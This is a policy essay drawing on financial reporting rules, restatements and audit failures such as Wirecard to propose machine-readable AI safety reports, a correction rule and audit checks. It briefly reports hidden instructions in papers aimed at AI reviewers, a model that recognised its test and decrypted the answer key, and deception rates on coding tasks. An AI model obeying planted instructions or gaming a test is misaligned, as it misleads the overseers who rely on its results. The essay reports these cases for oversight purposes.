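Thomson Reuters quotes the SEC's view that violations would have been "significantly more difficult" to detect without machine-readable data. This is plausible, but the SEC has not published how many of its software's warnings were false alarms. Someone also has to act on the warnings. The SEC brought only 10 accounting and auditing cases in 2025, 68% fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*.

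### Wrong tags and private vocabularies

In *Does It Add Up?*, Debreceny, Farewell, Piechocki and colleagues (2010) checked the first compulsory XBRL filings, from about 400 large companies. A quarter of the filings contained calculation errors, and the median error was about $9 million. Often the preparer had entered a positive number where the dictionary required a negative one, or the reverse.

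A company can also create its own tag when the dictionary lacks a suitable term. *Flex or Break?* (2011) found that 40% of the custom tags it studied were unnecessary because a standard tag with the same meaning already existed. Anyone who searches for the standard tag will miss figures labelled with an unnecessary custom tag.

Tagging quality has improved since 2012, according to research cited in *The Promise of Structured Data* (2020), a speech by then SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee. But Lee also pointed to errors in tags as basic as revenue and net income, and noted that the SEC does not require auditors to check tags. An investor might reasonably assume that the audit opinion covers the tags.

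The evidence on investors is mixed. The SEC staff list many studies that link XBRL to more informative share prices, cheaper borrowing and a smaller advantage for insiders. They also cite one contrary study, Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), which found that in the first year, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around annual reports from companies required to use XBRL. A wider gap usually means traders fear that others know more than they do. Large investors may have learned to use the data first. Fleming mentions a Belgian study in which banks charged lower interest to private companies that supplied XBRL accounts, but those companies volunteered, so they may have been safer borrowers anyway.

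In a 2023 speech, SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce argued that the agency was adding tagging rules without a strategic plan or a proper count of their costs (Nicodemus, 2023). That criticism would apply even more to a law that required machine-readable data without specifying a format.

### Two AI clauses with no format

The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". This requirement and the reports both begin in January 2027. It does not cover the framework, the audit report or basic facts such as the model's release date. California's SB 53 has no such requirement.

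The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives repeats the Illinois wording but applies it to "the summaries described in this subsection". The subsection requires "information relating to" a list of topics but doesn't describe any summaries, so a developer could argue about what the clause covers.

Neither the federal bill nor the Illinois clause defines "machine-readable" or sets a schema, meaning a fixed list of fields with a definition for each. Federal law elsewhere defines "machine-readable" as a format that a computer can easily process without human intervention or loss of meaning. The federal bill would allow but not require the Under Secretary of Commerce to choose formats, and the Illinois clause assigns that choice to nobody. Developers could therefore publish in incompatible formats and all claim to comply.

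Structured disclosures are still useful now that language models can read ordinary prose, because models make mistakes with prose and tables. The SEC staff report cites a 2025 study by Farr and colleagues, in which models sometimes confused thousands with millions when given accounts as ordinary web pages. These errors almost disappeared when the models were given XBRL. More importantly, no model can recover a fact that the developer left out. A compulsory field for refusals would make it obvious when a developer had not reported them.

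### Formats that developers could adapt

Several formats already hold part of what a safety report needs.

Hugging Face lets developers put test results in a structured block at the top of a model card, with fields for the task, dataset, metric and score. This format suits public leaderboards, but a score alone would not show how many questions the model refused.

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for listing software components, and both now cover AI models. CycloneDX can record a performance score with its margin of error. SPDX's "decision threshold" field holds the cutoff a model uses to sort cases into categories, not a limit above which the model is dangerous.

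The logs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, are much closer to what an auditor needs. They record the model, the settings, the number of attempts, and every question, answer and score. A developer could not publish a full log of a secret biology test, because it would reveal the questions. In 2026, a group of evaluation researchers called the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format for results from Inspect and other tools.

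NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language would better fit claim (b), that all 40 releases passed review. It describes security controls and the results of testing them, and federal agencies use it when they approve cloud services.

These formats mostly serve people who compare models or track software. Their standard fields don't include a developer's danger threshold or the date the developer set it, so somebody would have to add both. XBRL could carry the same data, since it is not limited to money and also works in JSON, a common data-exchange format (XBRL US, 2026). The format matters less than having one dictionary, which NIST or a new standards board could maintain.

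### Claim (a) as a record

Here is the example developer's 41% biology score in JSON, with 360 refusals as before:

```
{
  "developer": "example-developer",
  "model_tested": "model-31.2",
  "model_released": "model-31.2",
  "test": "biology-test-v2",
  "test_date": "2026-09-28",
  "release_date": "2026-10-06",
  "questions": 1200,
  "correct": 492,
  "wrong": 348,
  "refused": 360,
  "score_if_refusals_fail": 0.41,
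  "score_if_refusals_succeed": 0.71,
  "attempts_per_question": 1,
  "threshold": 0.60,
  "threshold_applies_to": "score_if_refusals_fail",
  "threshold_set_on": "2026-01-05",
  "log_hash": "9f3c..."
}
```

On receiving the disclosure, software could check that the counts of the three kinds of answer add up to 1,200, that both scores follow from those counts, and that the test came before the release. The last field is a hash of the full test log. An auditor can use it later to confirm that the developer has not changed the log, without the developer having to publish the questions.

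Most of these values already exist in the testing software, so the work should take far less time than tagging accounts. Even at the SEC's 53 hours per filing, 40 reports would take 2,120 hours a year, about one full-time job.

A regulator with a year of such records could run these queries:

1. **Find every threshold that rose between two reports on the same test.** If the developer's next model scored 66% and its threshold had moved from 60% to 75%, this query would find it. The regulator could then see whether the developer set the new threshold before or after the test, and ask why.
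2. **Find every report in which the tested and released versions differ.** At the example developer, this should return the two models that staff tested only in an earlier version.
3. **Count the scores just below each threshold.** This is the AI version of the missing 4s. Suppose that across all developers with a 60% threshold, 12 scores fell between 58% and 60%, and only two between 56% and 58%. If both bands were equally likely, a split that lopsided towards the threshold would happen less than 1% of the time.

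The third result would need careful handling because successive models from one developer tend to score alike, so the 14 scores are not really independent. The regulator also could not simply compare scores below 60% with scores above it, because a developer may hold back a model that crosses the threshold, and then there would be no report for that model.

### Where tagging falls short

The SEC compares thousands of companies, but there may be only about ten large frontier developers. If each published 40 reports a year, one official who spent an hour on each could read them all in ten weeks. Machine-readable records would therefore save less labor than XBRL does, and statistical tools for finding outliers would have little to compare. The records would be useful mainly for tracking one developer over time and finding missing information.

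Comparisons between developers would also be weak while each writes its own tests. Much like a custom tag, a private biology test makes results hard to compare, because 41% on one test may represent more skill than 60% on another. The dictionary could give each shared test, such as the 350 virology questions that OpenAI reported, a common name and mark the rest as private. Regulators should avoid ranking developers on private tests.

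A correctly formatted record can also be wrong. If staff copied the released model's identifier into both version fields, the second query would miss the two models. An auditor would have to compare the record with the test log to catch the error, so the SEC's decision to leave XBRL tags outside the audit is a poor precedent. When a record is wrong, the developer should publish a new version and keep the old one visible. Otherwise, the first query could miss a threshold that the developer had quietly changed.

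Companies may also start writing for the software that reads their disclosures. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that automated downloads of US annual and quarterly reports grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016. Companies that expected more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process. After researchers published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, these companies also used fewer of those words.

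An AI developer could do the same with the prose in its safety reports, and would know better than most how a language model reads them. Some academics have gone further and hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to praise them. In *"Positive review only"* (2025), Nikkei reported finding 17 such papers. A regulator that used a language model to read safety reports would need to strip out hidden text first, and should have people read a random sample of the reports in full.

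## Correcting a disclosure that proves wrong

Some published figures turn out to be wrong even when a company tags and audits them carefully. US securities rules set out what a company must do about an error in its accounts, while the AI laws mostly let the developer decide how to handle one in its safety disclosures.

### From an error to a restatement

The company first has to decide whether it made an error. *Assessing Materiality* (Munter, 2022), a statement from the SEC's acting chief accountant, gives the GAAP definition of an error as a mathematical mistake, a mistake in applying GAAP, or the oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared the accounts. Revising an estimate because circumstances changed does not count as correcting an error. Suppose the example developer expected customers to leave 2% of their bills unpaid, and a recession then raised the figure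 to 3%. It would use 3% from now on and leave last year's accounts unchanged, because 2% was reasonable at the time. But if it had arrived at 2% by overlooking a large customer's bankruptcy, last year's accounts would contain an error.

The company then judges whether the error was material to the old accounts, and this determines how visible the correction will be.

| Correction | When companies use it | What investors see |
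|---|---|---|
| Full restatement ("Big R") | The error was material to the old accounts | A warning not to rely on them, then corrected accounts |
| Revision ("little r") | The error was immaterial to the old accounts, but leaving it or correcting it all at once would materially distort this year's | Corrected old figures in the next report |
| Out-of-period adjustment | The error is immaterial either way | A correction within this year's results |

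Equity Methods' *What Companies Should Know about the SEC's New Clawback Rule* explains that the last of these is not a restatement, because it leaves the old figures unchanged.

For a full restatement, the company must warn investors under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K within four business days of concluding that they should no longer rely on the old accounts. It can put most other news from those four days in a quarterly or annual report due then, but according to the SEC (2017), an Item 4.02 warning needs its own filing. The four days start when the company reaches that conclusion, not when it first suspects a problem, so an investigation can go on for months before investors hear anything.

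The company also has to reassess its controls, because even a small error can reveal a material weakness.

### Small errors that matter

By the late 1990s many companies and auditors treated any error below 5% as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999) accepted 5% as a first step but rejected it as a complete test. It listed circumstances that can make a small error material, and several have close counterparts in AI safety.

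| The error in the accounts | The error in a safety report |
|---|---|
| Turns a loss into a profit | Moves a score from above the danger threshold to below it |
| Hides a change in a trend | Hides that each new model is closer to the threshold |
| Hides a breach of a loan agreement or regulation | Hides a breach of the developer's framework |
| Raises managers' pay | Allows a launch on which bonuses depend |
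| Affects something the company can measure precisely | Affects a count of right answers, not a judgment about risk |

Suppose the example developer's executives get a bonus if revenue grows by 10%. Wrongly booking the whole $1.2 million from the October contract would overstate revenue by less than 0.2%, but it could lift growth from 9.9% to 10.1%. Under SAB 99, that error could well be material.

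Companies have also argued to the SEC's staff that even a large error was immaterial because investors ignore the line it affects, other companies made the same mistake, or a second error canceled out the first. Munter reports that these arguments did not persuade the staff, and that larger errors are harder to excuse.

### Errors that build up

A company can also repeat a small error every year. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), or SAB 108, gives the example of a company that overstates its expenses by $20 a year for five years, leaving its balance sheet with a $100 liability it does not owe.

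Companies used to measure this error in one of two ways. The "rollover" method counts only the error that arose in this year's income, which is $20. The "iron curtain" method counts everything wrong with the balance sheet at year-end, which is $100. A company that used only the rollover method could call $20 immaterial every year and never remove the false liability. A company that used only the iron curtain method could miss an error in income. If it removed the whole $100 in year five, the balance sheet would be right and the company would find no error. But that year's expense would be $80 too low, because only $20 of the correction belongs to year five.

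Since 2006 the SEC's staff have expected companies to use both methods and to adjust the accounts if either shows a material error. If the $80 would materially distort year five, the company also corrects the earlier years' figures the next time it publishes them. It does not have to amend the old reports if the error was immaterial to them.

### How often companies restate

Companies made 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 the year before and the second-lowest total in 20 years, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*. The total can jump when many companies make the same mistake. In 2021, special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shell companies that raise money to buy a private business, made more than 1,000 restatements. Many of these SPACs had accounted wrongly for the same kind of security.

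Full restatements are less common. PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) puts the rate at around 3% of companies a year from 2005 to 2024, excluding most SPAC cases. In 29% of these restatements, the company had changed auditors within the previous year, compared with 11% of companies generally. A new auditor may notice errors the last one missed, although companies in trouble may also change auditors more often.

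Munter reports that revisions made up about 35% of restatements in 2005 and nearly 76% in 2020. Better controls might explain the increase, since they should catch large errors first. But Munter also saw materiality analyses that seemed biased towards a revision, and companies have good reason to prefer one. *Stock Price Reactions to Item 4.02 Disclosures in SEC Form 8-K Filings*, an analysis of more than 8,000 warnings from 2004 to 2023, found that share prices fell after the warnings and kept falling. For restatements in the late 1990s, the average drop was about 9% in two days.

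Investors eventually react to quiet corrections too. In *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the accounting researcher Rachel Thompson compared revisions that met at least one common test of materiality with those that met none. Share prices fell further over a month, but not over three days, after revisions that met a test. This suggests that investors found the important errors without a warning, but took longer to do so.

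### Taking back executives' pay

Congress decided in 2010 that executives should not keep bonuses based on wrong figures, but the SEC did not finish the rule until October 2022. Under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), a listed company must recover the excess incentive pay that its executive officers received during the three fiscal years before the restatement. According to BCLP's *SEC approves executive officer incentive compensation clawback rules* (2022), this applies even if the executives did nothing wrong. If the example developer were listed and its growth were restated to 9.9%, its executives would have to return the bonus for reaching 10%.

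The rule covers revisions as well as full restatements. Revisions usually did not trigger the voluntary pay-recovery policies that many companies already had. Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, found that 29% of revisions met at least one test of materiality. Companies were 15% to 29% more likely to report these suspect revisions when their managers stood to lose pay over a full restatement. The companies had chosen their own policies, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But Posner describes a study of 112 senior finance officers that also suggests executives resist restatements to protect their pay.

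The SEC's economists expected that covering both kinds would weaken this incentive, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*. Peirce (2022), one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, objected that the SEC had not substantiated its worry about opportunistic revisions, and that companies might have to pursue trivial amounts. The rule does not cover out-of-period adjustments, so executives may still try to have errors classified as small enough to be corrected that way. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between companies and the SEC and found that managers usually called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings. The SEC had chosen to question these cases, so they are probably not typical.

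Early results are fairly encouraging. Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper in which companies newly affected by the rule hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees, without making executive pay less dependent on performance. Only eight of the 235 companies that flagged an error correction in 2025 recovered pay, up from two in 2024, according to National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026). Macy's recovered $600,000 after misclassifying over $150 million of delivery expenses.

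### A biology score of 57% or 63%

Suppose the example developer published a biology score of 41%, or 492 right answers out of 1,200, but its grading program had rejected right answers that were worded in an unexpected way. If the program wrongly rejected 192 answers, the true score is 57%. If it rejected 264, the true score is 63%. Either way, the published score is an error, because the answers were in the log all along. If a researcher instead found a better prompt six months later that raised the score to 63%, that would be a changed estimate.

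At 63% the error is clearly material. The score is above the 60% threshold, so the safety committee should have considered the model before release but did not. The developer should warn readers at once, publish a corrected report and decide whether customers can keep using the model.

The 57% case is harder because the model would have passed anyway, so a developer could argue that the error changed no decision. But this case also calls for a full correction with a warning, although the model can probably stay in use. Readers thought the model was 19 points below the threshold when it was three points below, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, and the next model might well cross the threshold. The error also concerns a simple count, so imprecision is no excuse for it. If the true score had been 43%, a note in the next report would have been enough.

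In both cases the developer also has to regrade every other test that used the same grading program. The program had marked 348 answers as wrong (the model refused the other 360 questions), but at least 192 of the 348 were right. A person who reread five of the 348 at random would have had about a 98% chance of noticing the fault, so the lack of such a check is a serious control failure.

### Five updates of two points each

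Now suppose the 41% was right, but the developer released five small updates without repeating the biology test and reported 41% each time. Each update added two points, so the fifth model would score 51%. SAB 108's rollover method would put the error at two points, the change from the latest update, while the iron curtain method would put it at ten, the full gap between the published score and what the model would now score.

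Testing every update might not solve this. A two-point rise is within the margin of error on 1,200 questions, so a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could conclude five times in a row that nothing had changed. It should also compare each model with the last one that had a full review.

The ten-point error is material even though 51% is below the threshold, because the gap to the threshold has fallen from 19 points to nine in about six weeks. Had the series started at 57%, the second update would have crossed the threshold. The correction should cover all five reports, with scores of 43%, 45%, 47%, 49% and 51%. If the developer corrected only the last one, readers would see a sudden ten-point jump and might attribute it to the fifth update.

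### What the AI laws require

The AI laws deal with corrections to several kinds of document, but not the one that contains the biology score.

| Document | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The developer may file an amended report | The reporting system must allow amendments |
| Safety framework | Publish a material change and the reasons within 30 days | Publish the reasons for a material change within 30 days |
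| Ownership filing | Up to $1,000 for each day false information stays uncorrected | $10,000 for each day of noncompliance, including false information |
| Outside adequacy assessment | Not required | The IVO must report within seven days if its favorable finding no longer holds |
| Transparency report | No explicit duty to correct | No explicit duty to correct |

Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could face a daily penalty for leaving a wrong office address in its ownership filing, but not specifically for leaving a wrong biology score on its website. The disclosure rules in California and New York closely match those in Illinois and do not appear to cover this case either. A developer must publish a new transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, but finding a grading fault doesn't modify the model. A court might treat leaving a known falsehood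 online as a new false statement.

The supplemental reports in section 5(i) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill are the nearest thing to an Item 4.02 warning. An IVO would have to file one if it found that its recommended fixes were no longer adequate, or that something the developer had told the government after an assessment was no longer accurate. The developer would then have 21 days to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion of that response. But the bill requires only the regular assessment reports to be published, so the public could go on reading a favorable assessment for months after the IVO had withdrawn it.

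Europe's voluntary Code of Practice goes further in one respect, because signatories agree to update a model's safety report when they have reason to think the report's justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. This covers changed estimates as well as errors, but signatories send the full report to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public.

### Corrections developers have made

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and stated in its system card that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI soon removed that line from the card, apparently without notice. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had found an error, changed its mind or just disliked the wording. The question would matter more today, because the state laws apply only to frontier models.

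That August, a chart in OpenAI's launch presentation for GPT-5 showed the model deceiving on 50% of a set of coding tasks, slightly worse than the older o3 model at 47.4%. The written announcement put GPT-5's rate at 16.5%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly acknowledged a "mega chart screwup". This mistake made the model look worse, and viewers caught it within hours because the bar's height didn't match its label.

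Anthropic published a more useful correction in March 2026. It had found that Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answer key, and that in nine other cases it had come across leaked answers online. Anthropic reran those questions and cut the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of only three questions in 1,266. The explanation mattered much more than the new score, because a model that recognizes a test and looks for the answers casts doubt on other results.

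### A correction rule

A developer could put the following rule in its own framework without waiting for a new law. From 2028, Illinois could then penalize the developer for breaking it.

1. **Trigger.** The rule applies when anyone finds credible evidence that a published safety claim was wrong, or that new information has made it misleading about a model still in use. The developer labels the first an error and the second an update.
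2. **Materiality.** Someone with no bonus tied to the launch decides within ten business days whether the problem is material. They consider the latest change and the total change since the last full review. A score that crosses a threshold is always material.
3. **Notice.** The developer publishes a warning within four business days of that decision, or of the ten-day deadline if it has not decided, and sends it to the regulator and the auditor.
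4. **Corrected report.** It publishes the corrected report within 30 days, checks every other report that the same fault could have affected, and explains what it has changed in its controls.
5. **Version history.** It keeps every version online with its date and a list of changes. Immaterial corrections go on the same list, and the auditor reviews them once a year.

The rule covers updates because a customer still using a model needs to know that a better prompt has raised its score to 63%. The ten-day limit is there because Item 4.02 has no deadline for reaching a conclusion, and the example developer would release another model about every nine days while still deciding.

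For the 63% case, the notice might read:

> On March 9 we concluded that readers should no longer rely on the biology score in our October 6 report on model 31.2. We reported 41%, but the correct score is 63%, which is above our danger threshold of 60%. Our grading program had marked 264 right answers as wrong. We are regrading 16 later reports that used the same program. Only approved laboratories can use the model for biology until our safety committee has reviewed it. We will publish a corrected report by April 8.

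### When penalties discourage correction

A developer that publishes this notice gives the attorney general most of what is needed for a case against it. If the penalty for the original mistake is large and the chance of discovery is small, keeping quiet may look like the better choice. Thompson's findings suggest that some managers respond to this incentive even in accounting, where auditors and regulators are much more likely to find the error.

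One answer is to waive the penalty for an honest mistake that a developer discovers on its own and corrects on time. Similarly, airlines can generally avoid a Federal Aviation Administration fine if they promptly report an inadvertent violation and fix its cause. The state AI laws already excuse false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer that carelessly failed to check its grading program might not qualify. A waiver would give that developer a reason to report the mistake.

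The waiver would also reduce the penalty for carelessness, so it should not cover a second error from the same fault, or an error that managers knew about and did not correct. It should cover only the false statement, so a model that scored 63% would still need the committee's approval, however promptly the developer admitted the mistake.

None of the AI laws requires a developer to recover a bonus that an executive earned by launching a model based on a wrong score. A developer that adopts such a policy should apply it to every correction that would have delayed the launch, whether or not the company calls the correction material. Otherwise, executives would have the same incentive to make revisions quietly that Thompson found in company financial reporting.

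## What financial audits have caught, missed and cost

Companies can correct only the errors that someone finds, and someone other than the auditor has usually found the frauds.

### Who finds fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC about 7%. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed more cases than auditors did.

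These shares somewhat understate auditors' contribution, because no fraud case follows when an auditor makes a company fix a false figure before publication. Most of the period also came before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms took effect. Even so, a system that relied on auditors alone would have missed most of these frauds.

### How much stays hidden

Frauds that nobody discovers are harder to study, but *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how common they are.

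Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies in 2001. When it collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists also looked for more frauds like Enron's. Economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. About 14.4% of the former Andersen clients had to correct accounts for more than clerical errors, compared with 4.9% of the others.

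Suppose that both groups had misreported equally often, and that the extra attention exposed everything at the Andersen clients. The share that ordinary scrutiny finds is then:

> 4.9% ÷ 14.4% = 34%

The same calculation gave 29% for frauds that auditors detected, 47% for shareholder lawsuits and 52% for SEC enforcement cases. The economists' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came out. If that is a third of the total, the true figure is about 10%.

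Either assumption could be wrong. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, ordinary scrutiny catches more than a third. The economists found no sign of this in eight measures of misreporting from before the collapse. The gap in corrected accounts also disappeared in 2004–2006, after the attention had faded. If some fraud at the Andersen clients stayed hidden, ordinary scrutiny catches less than a third.

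The new auditors may also have reopened debatable judgments to protect themselves from a disgraced predecessor's mistakes, so some of the extra corrections may have been caution rather than hidden fraud. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any court ruled on intent. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to the size of the problem around 2001, and today's figure could be quite different. *Fraud Power Laws* cites similar estimates, that 10% to 22% of firms misreport each year.

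### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth more than Deutsche Bank when it joined Germany's leading share index in 2018. EY had audited it for over a decade and given its accounts clean opinions, according to City A.M.'s *EY 'failed to request Wirecard bank statements for three years'*. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts. South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing* put that at around a quarter of the balance sheet. FF News reported that Wirecard soon admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

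One of the simplest tests in auditing should have exposed this. The auditor writes to the bank, using contact details it found independently, and the bank sends the balance directly to the auditor. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that EY did not check directly with OCBC, a Singapore bank, between 2016 and 2018. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held an escrow account there, according to Fortune (2020).

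EY called the fraud elaborate and argued that even a very thorough audit could miss such a scheme, Fortune reported. This was a fair defence for the later stages, when EY saw statements attributed to two Philippine banks that the banks then called spurious. An EY partner also told German legislators that the firm had put extra staff and hours into the 2018 accounts and had no basis for refusing to sign them, according to The National. But the extra hours did not replace the need to check with the bank. The KPMG partner who led a special audit of Wirecard said his team's work "was not rocket science", NZ Herald reported. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients for two years.

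The warnings came from an employee and the press, as they had in cases from the 2010 study. A Wirecard lawyer in Singapore passed documents to the Financial Times, which published its suspicions in 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against the journalists.

An AI auditor who accepts screenshots of a test log makes the same mistake. If the example developer rents its computers, the auditor can ask the cloud company directly how much computing the developer used on the day of the biology test. If the developer owns its data centers, the auditor has no cloud company to ask and needs direct access to the systems.

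### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors promise. Auditors promise reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Many readers take a clean opinion to mean that there is no fraud and that the company is safe, but Silicon Valley Bank had a clean opinion when it failed.

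EY appealed to this gap in its defense, but the gap has three causes. No audit could meet some expectations, such as predicting every bankruptcy. Other expectations are reasonable but go beyond what the standards require. In other cases, the standards require the work and the auditor fails to do it properly. EY's failure to question OCBC looks like the third kind, so explaining the limits of audits better would not have helped Wirecard's investors.

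For AI the gap could easily be wider. If the example developer announced that it had "passed an independent safety audit", many people would assume its models were safe, even though the auditor had confirmed only that staff carried out the required reviews. The auditor should state on the first page of its report that it gives no opinion on claim (c), which is that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its contract should require the developer to repeat that statement whenever it advertises the result.

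### What section 404(b) costs

Section 404(b), which requires an auditor's report on internal controls, is the best-studied part of the American system because researchers can compare companies that must get the report with companies that are exempt.

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that audit fees at 98 companies that lost the exemption rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid for early practice runs. One exempt biotechnology company expected its audit bill to double to $1 million. GAO warns that its sample may not represent other companies.

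Small companies pay more to comply relative to their size. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025) puts the average yearly cost of complying with the whole act at $1 million for companies with less than $1 billion of publicly held shares, and $2 million for those with more than $10 billion. A company more than ten times as large pays only about twice as much. For the example developer, GAO's $219,000 would be about 0.04% of revenue.

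### What companies and investors get for it

Large companies tend to make fewer errors anyway, so a fair test compares companies just above the exemption threshold with those just below. One such study, cited by Cunningham, found that companies subject to section 404 had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments managers can use to move profit from one year to another. But companies can deliberately stay below the threshold, for example by buying back shares, so those just below may include some with problems to hide.

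In 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with under $100 million of revenue. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) describes a study that found no significant decline in the quality of these companies' controls or accounts. Many low-revenue companies have fairly simple accounts, though, so the result may not apply to a large manufacturer.

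Restatement rates are also hard to interpret. GAO reports these SEC figures for 2014–2016:

| Type of company | Auditor's report on controls | Companies with a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| At least $700 million of publicly held shares | Required | 1.5% |
| $75 million to $700 million | Required | 2.7% |
| Less than $75 million | Exempt | 2.5% |
| Newly listed "emerging growth" companies | Exempt | 4.0% |

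The two middle groups restated their accounts at almost the same rate, although only one needed the auditor's report. Perhaps the report does little, or perhaps mid-sized companies have more complicated accounts and would have made more errors without it.

The auditor's report has a poor record as an early warning. GAO cites a study in which only 34% of companies that later restated their accounts had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the figures were wrong or in the year before. The rest had a favorable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public.

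Evidence on the cost of raising money is mostly indirect. The SEC cites research that links weak controls to a higher cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders demand. GAO found studies in which investors seemed less sure of the value of emerging growth companies, but those companies are exempt from other disclosure rules too. GAO asked credit rating agencies about companies that get the auditor's report voluntarily. Two representatives said the report would raise their confidence, and a third said it might not affect a rating.

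Fewer than 6% of exempt companies get one voluntarily. Most managers evidently think it is not worth the money, though they have little reason to consider the benefits to people outside the company.

### The dispute over narrowing it

Cunningham told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that companies now design controls for auditors to test rather than to catch errors, and that auditors spend hours on paperwork that should go to difficult accounting judgments. He cited nearly 480 restatements in 2024, and figures for 2013 to 2022 in which only 8% to 26% of management's control reports identified the relevant problem before a material restatement. He wants the rules to depend on a company's risk instead of its size.

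The early-warning figures are strong evidence. The restatement count is weaker evidence because careful auditors can raise it by finding more errors. The count fell in 2025.

In 2011, the SEC's own accountants advised against exempting mid-sized companies from section 404(b), because costs had fallen and they found no evidence that changing the rule would encourage more companies to go public (Claims Journal, 2011). Georgiev (2026) pointed out that the SEC's proposal to raise the threshold to $2 billion would exempt GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and has $144 billion of publicly held shares and about 75,000 employees. It would no longer need the auditor's report because it has been a separate listed company for less than five years.

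The comment period on the SEC's proposal ended in July, and the SEC had not adopted it by the end of October. At its June 2025 hearing, the House Subcommittee on Capital Markets had also considered a draft bill that would make the SEC revise its thresholds (*Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2025). According to the accounting firm Schneider Downs, some commenters suggested requiring the auditor's report again when an exempt company discloses a material weakness or a significant restatement. That seems a sensible compromise, although the requirement would usually return after the damage was done.

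A rough calculation suggests why the dispute is so hard to settle. The SEC expects its proposal to exempt 1,596 companies. At GAO's median of $219,000 each, they would save about $350 million a year, and probably more because they are larger than the companies GAO studied. Together they make up roughly 6% of the stock market, or about $2 billion each on average. Dyck and colleagues put the average cost of a fraud at 16% of a company's share value, or about $310 million for a company of this average size. One or two extra frauds a year would cancel the savings. By the same estimates, about 160 of these companies commit fraud in an average year, so no study could detect one or two more.

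### Frauds that nobody attempts

The largest benefit of auditing may be that it deters managers from attempting fraud. Measuring this effect would require a similar group of companies without audits, but every US public company must be audited, and private companies that skip audits differ in too many other ways. A rise in detected fraud could mean either better auditors or more dishonest managers.

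The Andersen study cannot show whether extra scrutiny deters misconduct, because it covers only misconduct that began before anyone expected that scrutiny. It does calculate how much deterrence would justify the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, assuming the act costs companies $19.9 billion a year. The act would pay for itself if it cut the share of companies committing fraud by about one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, but the study did not measure whether it had done so.

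A randomized trial could answer part of the question, as one did for pollution audits in Gujarat. In 2005 the SEC ran a market experiment in which it suspended some limits on short selling for every third stock on a ranked list and compared the results. It could exempt a random half of the 1,596 companies first and wait a few years before deciding on the others.

AI regulators can collect a baseline error rate before audits become universal. Illinois will require transparency reports throughout 2027 but no audits until 2028. If developers kept their test logs, the first auditors could recheck a sample of the 2027 reports, and regulators could compare the error rate with what later audits find.

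### Judging auditors of rare disasters

Many errors in financial reporting come to light. GAO cites a study of 18,797 restatements over 25 years, of which 312 (less than 2%) involved fraud, still enough cases to look for patterns. Investors who lose money can also sue, and their lawyers have a strong reason to find out what the auditor missed.

Even this feedback can be slow. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court ruled that investors' test case against EY over Wirecard was inadmissible. The investors' lawyers want to resume the individual suits (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported in November that about 50,000 shareholders would probably get nothing.

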